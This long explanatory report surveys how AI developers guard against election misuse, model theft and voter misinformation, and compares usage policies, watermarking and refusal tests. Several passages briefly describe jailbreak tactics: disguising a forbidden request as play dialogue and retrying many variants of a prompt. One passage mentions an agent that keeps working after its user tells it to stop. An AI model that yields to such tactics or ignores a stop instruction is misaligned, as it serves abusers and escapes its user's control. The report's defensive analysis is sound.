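# How AI companies guard against election misuse, abuse of their products and theft of their models

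## What are safeguards in AI deployment, and what are they meant to stop?

A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI model it has deployed. The models here are general-purpose systems, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and code on request and increasingly carry out whole tasks on a computer. Their safeguards include written rules for users, training that makes a model refuse certain requests, programs that scan conversations for abuse, checks on who opens an account, and computer security that protects the model from theft. Developers adopted most of these voluntarily, under pledges that governments brokered in 2023 and 2024, although some developers now also have legal reporting duties. The safeguards a developer can use depend largely on how people access the model.

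### How people reach a model

Most people use AI through a chatbot app. The developer runs both the app and the model behind it, so it knows which account is being used, keeps the conversation, and can block a reply or close the account. It can also show notices in the app. Anthropic's app, Claude.ai, shows an election banner in some countries that directs people who ask about voting to an authoritative source. Anthropic explains this on its Transparency Hub, where it describes its voluntary commitments.

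Businesses more often use the API, the interface through which their own software calls a model directly. If a bank builds a help desk this way, the AI developer sees requests from the bank but may not know which customers typed them. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic, which can include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to look for abuse, according to OpenAI's *Your data*. Some customers get approval for "zero data retention", which keeps their content out of the logs and makes them responsible for ensuring that their own users follow the rules. OpenAI's automated systems still check each of these customers' interactions as it happens, but OpenAI can no longer look across interactions. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, OpenAI (2026) concedes that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone looks at several interactions together.

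OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to regain that view without reading their customers' files. OpenAI's automated system looks for patterns in encrypted content and reports only the type and severity of a problem to the company. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, in which the monitoring data can be kept in the customer's own cloud storage and warnings go to the customer's staff.

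Other businesses rent models from a cloud provider, in which case the developer may see very little. On Bedrock, the model-rental service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), models run in accounts that Amazon's staff operate and that developers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Data protection*. Amazon runs its own automated checks. As of April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed Amazon to share anonymised statistics from those checks with a model's developer, but not prompts or outputs. The terms for the strongest models have since changed. In June 2026 Amazon blocked requests to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, unless the customer agreed to share data with the model provider, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* now says that Bedrock customers must generally switch on retention, but that the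 retained data stays with AWS. The developer's access also depends on which AWS product the customer chooses, since Anthropic holds the data if the customer buys the same model through Claude Platform on AWS.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as by opening web pages, running code or sending messages. People use agents through an app or an API, so the developer can see much the same of the model itself as before, but the agent's actions can affect computers that belong to someone else. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* makes users responsible for whatever their agents do through browsers and connected systems.

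Some developers let anyone download the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever holds a copy can run it without the developer's safeguards. According to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a developer that offers a model through an API can watch how people use it, tighten the safeguards, and update or withdraw the model, but after releasing the weights it can do little beyond trying to enforce a licence. One technical measure, tamper-resistant training, is meant to make a model's refusals hard to remove, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no mention of it in any of the developers' documentation it examined. This matters because open-weight models are capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put them less than a year behind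 the leading closed models.

### Three routes to harm

The most familiar route to harm is misuse, in which a user deliberately uses a model to do damage, such as by running a network of accounts posing as voters or breaking into a hospital's computers. A product can also cause harm that nobody intends, such as when a chatbot tells a voter the wrong place to vote. Someone may also steal the model or break into the developer's systems, bypassing the product entirely.

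The 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (the broad social effects of widespread use), according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Under that scheme, a wrong answer about voting is a malfunction, and so is an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop. Theft has no category of its own, presumably because the harm from a stolen model depends on what the thief does with it. Safeguards against theft still need separate treatment, because guarding a server is quite different work from reading abuse reports.

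A developer's first safeguard against misuse is a usage policy, its published rules on what people may and may not do with its products. Anthropic's policy, for example, forbids mass automated calls to voters that hide their artificial origin. The developer also trains the model to refuse forbidden requests. An input that gets around this training is called a jailbreak. For example, someone might ask for bomb-making instructions as dialogue for a play, and the model writes the scene. Some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work.

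Because refusals can fail, developers add classifiers. A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that sorts text, images or accounts into categories. For example, it might check every prompt and flag those that ask for help with ransomware. A classifier can flag a harmless request (a false positive), such as a nurse asking about a lethal dose in order to avoid giving one, or miss a harmful request (a false negative), such as a user asking for a phishing email but calling it a marketing exercise.

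The harm from false positives depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are abusive. Suppose, hypothetically, that one account in 10,000 is abusive, and that a classifier catches 99% of those accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about a hundred innocent users for every abuser it catches. The same problem arises in any search for rare behaviour in a large group. This is a good reason for the UK government's advice that companies sample blocked material to estimate their false positive rates and let users appeal. Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they broke the rules.

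These safeguards do little when the product misinforms an honest user, because there is nobody to ban. For this problem, companies test the answers themselves and add features that steer people to better information. Anthropic states the date Claude's training data ends in the standing instructions it gives the model on Claude.ai, and it tests whether Claude searches the web when a question about an election depends on recent facts. The instructions and the election banner are features of Anthropic's own app, so a company that builds a chatbot on the API has to write its own instructions and design its own notices.

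Preventing theft requires conventional security, which means giving few employees access to the model's weights, locking down machines, and watching for insiders who might copy the weights. RAND, an American research institute, defines five levels of such security.

Developers also use red-teaming, or authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard, to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. For example, before releasing a model, a company might pay specialists to try to get it to write fake polling-station notices.

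### Why the safeguards depend on each other

These defences depend on one another. For example, account bans, usage logs and classifiers guard against misuse, but they run on the developer's servers, so anyone who steals the model's weights can use the model without them. The UK government also raised the concern that a thief might take a model before the developer has finished applying its safeguards.

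Account checks matter for a similar reason. Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5.2 goes only to approved partners, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. A login is therefore much of what keeps criminals from using the less restricted version. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen or misappropriated credentials of business customers, which it says are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. Bans also do little if an abuser can open a new account in a minute, so the UK government suggested identity checks on API users, with stricter checks where the risk is higher.

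Security also depends on monitoring. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic forbids this without its permission. Securing the servers doesn't prevent distillation, and each request looks like ordinary use, so the people who monitor for abuse have to catch it.

The usual response to these risks is defence in depth, which means putting safeguards at several stages so that one failure does not become a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report* argued for this approach in November 2025 and cited tests that suggest why developers need it. Sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

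### Where the categories came from

The list of what a responsible developer should do took shape in less than a year, and at first it did not include abuse monitoring or election safeguards. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AGORA's archived copy of the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. The companies promised to red-team their models for misuse and national security risks, protect unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders, reward people who report weaknesses, and add watermarks or other marks of origin to AI-generated sound and images.

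In their 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House, AI companies did not promise to monitor users for abuse. The closest they came was promising to share information about attempts to get around safeguards. The commitments did not mention elections either. Where they referred to particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful than any then on the market. The Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

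The British government filled the gap on monitoring with "Emerging processes", a document published on 27 October 2023 ahead of a summit on AI safety. It listed nine kinds of practice. Six came from the July commitments, and the government suggested two others, including "Preventing and Monitoring Model Misuse". This covered filters on inputs and outputs, limits on suspicious accounts, identity checks, and plans for withdrawing a model from service in an emergency. The document described all of the practices as optional.

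Three days later, the G7 released its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which is also voluntary and lists eleven actions. It asks developers to watch for patterns of misuse after release and to secure their model weights. It touches on politics only briefly, listing threats to democratic values, including the facilitation of disinformation, among the risks developers should test for.

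In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies reaffirmed most of the July 2023 list and also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies that specify which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards and when the company would hold a model back. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the text. By December 2025, four more companies had signed and twelve developers had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All twelve frameworks cover safeguards on deployed models, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company among the original sixteen, was not among the twelve.

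The Seoul text called for frameworks on severe risks, which companies mostly took to mean biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. METR mentions election interference only as an example of what highly persuasive models might make possible, a danger that only a minority of frameworks cover. Companies made specific promises about elections in a separate pledge, the Munich accord of February 2024.

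### How one developer arranges them today

Anthropic (2025) said it opened its Transparency Hub in February 2025 because different pledges had many overlapping documentation requirements, which it hoped to meet in one place. In the July 2026 version, most of the material is under broad headings such as risk assessment and cybersecurity. Image-based sexual abuse, terrorist and extremist content, and election integrity each have a separate section because they "have their own dedicated sets of commitments."

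The election section covers two of the routes to harm. Anthropic uses classifiers and human reviewers to find misuse, such as deceptive campaigning and election fraud, while the banner and the web-search tests are for honest users who might get a wrong answer. The general methods for catching abusers, including the use of investigators to trace one operation across many accounts, are listed under "Policy Prohibitions". The cybersecurity heading covers both protecting Anthropic's own systems and limiting customers who might use Claude to attack other people's. For protecting model weights, the hub refers to the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations.

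The hub is limited as evidence because it is Anthropic's description of its own work, and some of the wording is vague. The election banner appears "when appropriate in select countries", and Anthropic "may employ" several of the risk assessment methods. The hub lists the classifiers but doesn't give their false positive or false negative rates.

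## What election-related uses do developers forbid, and do their models refuse them?

The big American developers forbid mostly the same election frauds, such as faking a candidate's words or telling people to vote on the wrong day. Their rules on honest campaigning differ. Anthropic lets a volunteer use Claude to help write a truthful email to 5,000 voters, OpenAI forbids using ChatGPT for this, and Google and xAI have no specific rule against it.

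### The frauds that nearly everyone bans

A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing and announced that the election was cancelled. The *Meta Election Integrity Letter* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin cites it as an example of what American voters might face. Such a video would break most developers' rules in two ways, since it impersonates a real person and could keep voters at home.

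Developers' rules on impersonation differ mainly in their exceptions. Anthropic bans content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, election authority or news outlet, but permits clearly disclosed satire. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) likewise covers only impersonation "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". Microsoft prohibits AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively fake a candidate's appearance, voice or actions. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid impersonating people and require a person's consent to use their realistic image or voice in ways that could confuse viewers about what is authentic. A campaign that made a fake video of its opponent and labelled it as AI would therefore probably comply with Google's policy, but would be less likely to comply with OpenAI's.

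xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, now goes by SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) has no clause on elections or voting. It does ban deceptive impersonation, fabricated endorsements and fake accounts, so most of the frauds above would still break some general rule. The policy analyst Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that xAI's product will happily endorse candidates.

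OpenAI explicitly bans voter suppression, which it calls "demobilization", and Anthropic bans attempts to lower turnout through deception or intimidation. Google bans misleading claims about democratic processes when the aim is to deceive. Meta's position is less clear because it both develops AI and owns Facebook and Instagram. In its plan for the midterms, Meta (2026) promised to enforce its rules against wrong information about when, where and how to vote, but the promise covers what people post, and Meta did not say there what its own chatbot, Meta AI, would refuse to write. Bernard noticed the same gap and found only a general ban on creating or promoting disinformation in the terms for Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models.

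Anthropic has the most detailed rules on deceptive accounts. It forbids sockpuppets (invented people who are really one operator), astroturfing (faking grassroots support), hiding who paid for a message, and setting up networks of supposedly unrelated websites so that search engines and chatbots will repeat their claims. The last rule is a response to a fairly new tactic of targeting the AI systems that voters will later consult. OpenAI's list is shorter and more concrete, and includes fake testimonials, fake voter letters and fake comments.

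Bernard's comparison also takes in smaller companies such as ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and Mistral, but it includes no Chinese developer.

### The disagreement over honest campaigning

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly the same rule on campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) announced a ban on using Claude for either, citing caution about a new technology. By that autumn, according to Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), its rules barred using Claude to promote any candidate, party or issue. OpenAI barred people from building applications for campaigning and lobbying, and said the ban would hold until it knew more about how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion.

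Anthropic then relaxed its blanket ban after users complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, according to the company's *Usage policy update* (2025). From September 2025 it prohibited only uses that deceived people, disrupted democratic processes, or involved "voter and campaign targeting". The current version no longer lists targeting among the forbidden political uses. It took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. A campaign could now apparently have Claude write a different honest message for each group of voters, provided it followed the separate rules on privacy.

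OpenAI kept its ban but defined it more narrowly. Its usage policies still forbid "political campaigning" in general terms. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines this as generating or distributing text, audio or images at scale that argue for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT to summarise polls, plan events, write internal memos and draft a speech. They may not use it to create campaign emails, texts, robocalls or social media posts at scale, to decide which voter gets which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to the public. OpenAI forbids tailored messages even if a person checks each one before it goes out.

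Oddly, OpenAI lets ChatGPT help write a speech that 20,000 people will hear in a stadium, but not a series of text messages to 200 supporters. The company seems to care most about whether a person delivers the message, which does limit volume because a candidate can give only so many speeches in a day.

OpenAI says it imposed the restriction to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. I think a stronger argument for the restriction concerns scrutiny.

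A television advert is public, so opponents and reporters can check it. If a campaign writes a separate argument for each of a million voters, hardly anyone sees more than one, and the campaign can promise contradictory things to different people. A ban based on volume also means OpenAI doesn't have to judge which political claims are true.

Anthropic's position is that the harm comes from lying and hiding, and that campaigns exist to persuade people. A ban on honest messaging also hurts a small campaign more than a rich one, which can hire writers. This position is hard to apply because Claude has to judge whether a political claim is misleading, often without being able to check who is asking or where the text will go. OpenAI has a similar problem, since a single request for a campaign email looks like everyday writing and the scale is visible only across many requests.

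Much of the dispute depends on whether personalised AI messages persuade people better than ordinary ones. If they do, huge numbers of honest messages could still swing an election towards whoever has the better software, and OpenAI's caution makes sense. Otherwise, its ban mostly gets in the way of legal speech. OpenAI called this the open question in 2024 but no longer mentions it in its current explanation.

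### Advertising, cartoons and security tools

OpenAI began showing adverts in some of its consumer products in 2026, but it refuses political ones for this election cycle. Google and Meta accept them in the US, but require political advertisers to complete a verification or authorisation process and say who paid. Meta also blocks new political adverts in the final week of the campaign, because opponents may have no time to answer new claims. Adverts that have already appeared can keep running.

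Google and Meta both want advertisers to disclose AI content. Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) reminds election advertisers to tick a box if an advert contains synthetic or digitally altered material. According to Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, advertisers must disclose realistic images, video or audio that show a real person saying or doing something they did not, or an invented person or event. Meta rejects adverts that break this rule, but a disclosed deepfake of an opponent can comply with it.

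Meta has narrowed the rule, according to its change log. It used to apply to anything "digitally created or altered", and now applies to media that advertisers create or edit with "third-party generative AI tools". As worded, it doesn't cover videos doctored by hand or anything made with Meta's own tools. Since June 2026 Meta has also checked automatically for third-party AI content, but it puts the resulting label in a panel behind a three-dot menu, which few viewers are likely to open.

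OpenAI said in an October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that requests for pictures of election interference, or pictures that might discourage voting, now produce cartoon-style illustrations. Someone who asks for a photograph of officials dumping ballots in a river would get a drawing instead. The idea is that people might take a photograph as evidence but would see a drawing as commentary, so satirists can still work. OpenAI's ban on election interference applies to the drawings too. This looks like a sensible compromise, but it doesn't stop someone from taking the same request to a tool with weaker safeguards.

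In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026) promised that Google would also limit misleading election images but did not explain how. In 2024 Google took the blunter approach of restricting which election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer. Bernard found that Gemini now responds to such questions. The quality of its answers is a separate issue from misuse.

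Some developers also give election officials security tools. OpenAI has offered state election authorities and registered makers of voting systems free access to models that find weaknesses in software, so that they can fix them before an attacker exploits them. Google offers its own cyber model through a programme called Fairwind. It also offers Project Shield, which keeps election websites running when attackers flood them with traffic. Anthropic had given selected partners, including some within the US government, access to its Mythos Preview model by June 2026, but Bernard found no election programme among its announcements. OpenAI's and Google's descriptions of what they offer don't show whether county election offices, which are often short of technical staff, use it.

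### Marking what AI has made

Provenance marking means recording in a file that AI made or edited it. Developers use two methods, which fail in different ways.

The first is C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A program that follows it attaches to each image a record of which tool made it and how it was later edited. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the image, and the toolmaker signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the image or the record. But the record is lost when someone takes a screenshot of the image or uploads the file to a site that removes attached data.

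Google's SynthID puts the mark in the content itself. In an image, it makes changes too faint for people to see, in a pattern that a matching detector can recognise. The mark can survive a screenshot because the screenshot copies the pattern too. Google applies SynthID to its AI-generated text, audio, images and video, and lets people check images, video and audio by asking Gemini whether AI made them. OpenAI added SynthID to its images in 2026 and kept C2PA metadata as well, because metadata can hold more information than a watermark. It is also previewing a public website that checks images for both marks.

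A determined person can remove both watermarks and metadata. Bernard points out that OpenAI concedes this in the FAQ for its checking tool. SpaceXSI forbids users to strip them, but that won't deter anyone who is already breaking the rules. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can often skip the marking step.

So a mark is good evidence that AI was involved, but its absence is hardly evidence of anything. Even a genuine mark can mislead, because Google's check also covers images that its AI only edited. A real photograph of a candidate taking a bribe might carry the mark because someone had sharpened it with Google's AI, and the candidate could then dismiss it as fake.

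### What became of the Munich accord

At the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, leading technology companies announced an accord to combat AI-generated content that could disrupt that year's elections. One of its main promises was provenance marking, which records where content came from. In GZERO Media's *Tech accord on AI & elections will help manage the ‘new reality’*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described plans to develop content credentials (signed C2PA records), detect deepfakes and give candidates a way to report them. He said the accord would not completely solve the problem, and spoke of its effect on elections "between now and the end of the year".

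Microsoft says it did at least part of what it had promised. In a 2024 reply to Senator Mark Warner, who had asked companies about their measures, it said it added content credentials to every image from its most popular consumer tools, including Copilot and Bing Image Creator. It was also piloting a tool that let campaigns in the US and EU sign their own material so that voters could check that a real video was real. The archive of Microsoft's *Defending Democracy Program* lists an expansion of these tools in April 2024 and a Societal Resilience Fund with OpenAI that May. This is Microsoft's own account, and even if it is accurate, the number of voters who saw a label is unknown.

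The technical work continued after the election year. Both marking methods are now more widespread than in 2024, and politicians can use YouTube's likeness detection to find AI copies of themselves and ask for their removal. Attention to elections has declined. Warner wrote to technology companies again in March 2026 to recommend measures against deceptive election content. As of June, Bernard could find no updated plan from Microsoft for the midterms.

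### Do the models refuse?

A ban on election misuse works only if the model refuses forbidden requests or the company catches the people who make them. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gives the most detailed public figures on refusals.

In the simplest test, Anthropic gave two Claude models 600 requests. Half were harmful, such as attempts to get Claude to write election misinformation. The other half were legitimate and included requests for campaign content, which reflects a change in Anthropic's position since 2024. Models were scored on refusing the harmful requests and helping with the legitimate ones, so a model that refused everything would score only 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or all but one of the 600 requests. Anthropic did not say whether Sonnet's mistake was helping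 with something harmful or refusing something harmless.

A model can score perfectly on 300 harmful requests and still sometimes comply with others. If Opus 4.7 complied with one harmful request in a hundred, it would still have about a 5% chance of complying with none of the 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out a failure rate much above 1% but not one just below it. At a 1% failure rate, a model that received 100,000 such requests would help with about 1,000 of them.

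Even that calculation assumes that the 300 requests resemble what abusers send. Anthropic says it based the prompts on how people talk to Claude about elections, but its earlier work suggests that such a test is hard to build. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes having outside experts write questions and a model produce hundreds more in the same style. When staff checked 64 of more than 700 questions about EU elections, they judged 89% relevant, and the irrelevant ones added noise. Another problem with testing refusals is that a request that openly states its bad purpose is much easier to refuse than one that hides it.

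Anthropic's second test was harder for this reason. It simulated conversations in which someone works towards an influence operation step by step, using tactics such as fake personas and fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time, and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Anthropic did not say how many conversations it simulated, so outsiders cannot calculate the margin of error.

Opus failed 6% of the time, but people who run influence operations can try repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%, for Opus and about 65% for Sonnet.

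Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the risk. Suppose Opus always fails on 6% of scenarios and never fails on the others. Someone who repeated one scenario ten times would still have only a 6% chance of success, but someone who tried different scenarios would eventually find one that works and could reuse it or share it. People also learn from refusals and reword their requests. But ten suspicious conversations from one account give Anthropic's monitoring ten chances to detect misuse, and the company says its deployed models run with extra monitoring and instructions that the test left out. An operation also needs a steady supply of material, so one bad answer achieves little unless the same approach keeps working.

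Before releasing Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a third test, which checked whether its models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without a person prompting each step. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic then removed the safeguards to see what the models could do, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic concluded that both would still need substantial human direction to run a real campaign.

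This is the most worrying result, because it suggests that by April 2026 these models could already do much of the work and that mainly their refusals kept them from doing it. The International AI Safety Report estimated in 2025 that the best downloadable models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that is right, people may soon be able to run a model of similar ability with no safeguards. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the April figures are already a little out of date.

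Anthropic wrote, ran and graded all three tests itself, although it released some of its automated tests in 2024 for others to use. OpenAI, Google and Meta gave no refusal rates for election misuse in their statements on the midterms. This leaves little public evidence on deepfakes, because Claude doesn't generate images, audio or video, and the companies whose tools do have said what they forbid but not how often their tools comply anyway. Bernard's comparison is independent, but it mostly covers what companies have announced.

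### AI-made adverts in the midterms

*AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, a summary by the news aggregator AllMind, describes parties, notably the national Republicans, running more and more deepfake adverts before the November 2026 midterms.

Mullin's letter to Meta mentions a fake video of James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, speaking directly to the camera. Much material of this kind may well be legal. AllMind counts 28 states with laws on AI in political adverts and reports no federal regulation, so whether an advert is legal can depend on where it runs. OpenAI supports a Senate bill that would ban people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. Bernard observes that the bill does not appear to put any burden on the companies whose models produce the content.

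The platforms' disclosure rules also don't cover every use of AI. Meta's rule applies only to realistic depictions, so an advertiser could use AI for an obviously artificial background without declaring it.

A campaign that wanted an AI video attacking its opponent could not have made it with Claude, and OpenAI forbids using its products for campaign video at scale. But neither Google's nor SpaceXSI's policy bans campaign material, and someone with a downloaded model needs no company's permission. OpenAI's ban can therefore keep its products out of a campaign's advertising without reducing the number of AI adverts that voters see. Reducing that number would require a rule that applies to the campaign itself or to every platform that carries its adverts.

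## Do chatbots give voters correct and balanced information?

Chatbots usually get the simplest voting facts right, such as the date of the election. They do worse on recently changed state rules, and they often leave out a step that a voter needs. Two outside groups tested them during the 2026 midterm campaign, and both found that more than a tenth of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date. Political balance is harder to measure. Companies publish scores meant to show whether a model treats two sides alike, but these scores don't help much when one side has its facts wrong.

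### How developers try to get voting facts right

A model's training data ends at a certain date, so without newer information it can't account for a deadline that a legislature moved last month. The main remedy is web search, in which the chatbot sends a query, reads some of the pages that come back and writes its answer from them. The model often decides whether to search, and Anthropic tested how often Claude does. It wrote more than 200 questions about the midterms, worded each one three ways, and ran the resulting prompts, more than 600 in all, through two models. Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time.

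Anthropic concluded that people who ask about the midterms are "consistently routed to up-to-date information", but the test shows only that Claude looked something up. It does not show that Claude found the right page, understood it and passed on the part the voter needed. Anthropic did not report how many answers were correct.

Search can also bring in new errors. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had no real data behind most of its polls. By then its numbers had appeared in AI answers about 15 midterm races, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026). The New York Times and other aggregators had picked up the polls too, so a chatbot that used only reputable sources could still have repeated them.

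For the midterms, Anthropic's election banner linked to TurboVote, a service of the nonpartisan organisation Democracy Works. The banner works even when Claude's answer is wrong, because it sits outside the generated text, but voters have to click on it. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* cites research that people rarely click on source links after reading an AI summary. Democracy Works has an interest in saying so, since it supplies election data to AI companies, but the point is plausible.

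OpenAI uses data from Democracy Works in ChatGPT's answers. Democracy Works compiles registration rules, deadlines and voting locations with state and local officials and watches for changes. ChatGPT also adds links to official sites. OpenAI announced on 20 October, two weeks before the election, that the feature was available across the US. It also arranged for the Associated Press to supply live vote counts for the US and Brazil after polls closed, so that ChatGPT would not have to piece together results from news stories.

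### What outside testers found

In an early test before the 2024 election, the AI Democracy Projects had more than 40 people, including election officials, journalists and AI experts, put voters' questions to five models, as Mufarech reported in *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (2024). They judged half of the answers inaccurate, according to Fast Company's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election*. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best but still got one answer in five wrong. Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019, but four of the five models wrongly answered that registration would close weeks before election day, CBS News reported.

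Two years later the results looked much better, at least on easy questions. *AI and Elections* (2026), by States United, a nonprofit that supports state election officials, tested the free version of ChatGPT and the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. In autumn 2025 the group found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. It found none in the 402 additional answers it collected in January and February 2026.

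The improvement is probably real, but the figure of zero overstates it. The second round covered three states instead of six and used different questions. Partway through that round, Google also began answering many election queries with only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which contain no claims that could be wrong.

States United thinks Google's switch from written summaries to lists left voters worse off, because 55.6% of the summaries had mentioned the state's official election site and the lists gave no such guidance. ChatGPT mentioned the site in 39.4% of its answers. The group also reports that when it asked Google's AI why the format had changed, the AI's reasons included making AI search easier to monetise. This is weak evidence about Google's motives, because a chatbot's answers are not a reliable source on why its developer made a decision.

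Chatbots made more errors on harder questions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 with 20 questions for each of ten states, asked in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. The researchers work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. Fifteen of each state's questions were ordinary ones, such as whether someone else may return your ballot. The other five contained a disputed claim, usually about fraud. For each ordinary question, the researchers first wrote a full correct answer from official sources. An AI model flagged possible problems in each response, and then seven analysts graded it.

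In English, 71% of answers to the ordinary questions were correct and complete. Another 16% were correct but unclear or missing something a voter might need, and 12% were wrong or outdated. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% correct and complete, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61% and 66%. Each model answered only 150 of these questions in English, so a score in the sixties has a margin of error of about eight points. The order of the bottom four therefore means little, but the gap between them and the top two is too large to be due to chance.

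Some of the mistakes could lead to people's votes not being counted. If the signature on an Arizona mail ballot didn't match the state's records, the voter had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix it. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days. For an election on Tuesday 3 November, a voter who trusted that answer could have turned up on the 10th, two days late. Each of the six models also wrongly said, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania officials could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had misdated the envelope. A court had ruled against such rejections in 2025.

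The models also left out information that they could give when asked directly. Utah asks voters to write a four-digit identification number on their mail ballots, but officials can check the signature instead if the number is missing. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. They also asked three broader questions about voting by mail in Utah. Of those 36 answers, nine mentioned the number, and only four of the nine explained what happens without it. Voters who don't know about a rule can't ask about it, so the broader questions are probably closer to real use.

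Every model gave worse answers in Spanish than in English. Overall, 71% of the English answers were correct and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. For Muse Spark, the Spanish figure was 38%. Most of the gap came from missing details, even though the Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones.

Dewey Square Group, a consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, ran the largest study. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the study had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products by late October. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and applied them to 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter into a mistake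 such as missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. If each product supplied about the same number of answers, the other four (three Google products and Perplexity) must have averaged around 7%. The problem with Spanish was different here. The products refused to answer, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

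### Why the error rates differ

These studies can give impressions of chatbots' election answers that range from error-free to nearly always flawed. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a 90% chance that an answer about the midterms is flawed, but it counts a partisan lean or a citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet as a flaw, as well as factual errors. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers contained at least one factual error.

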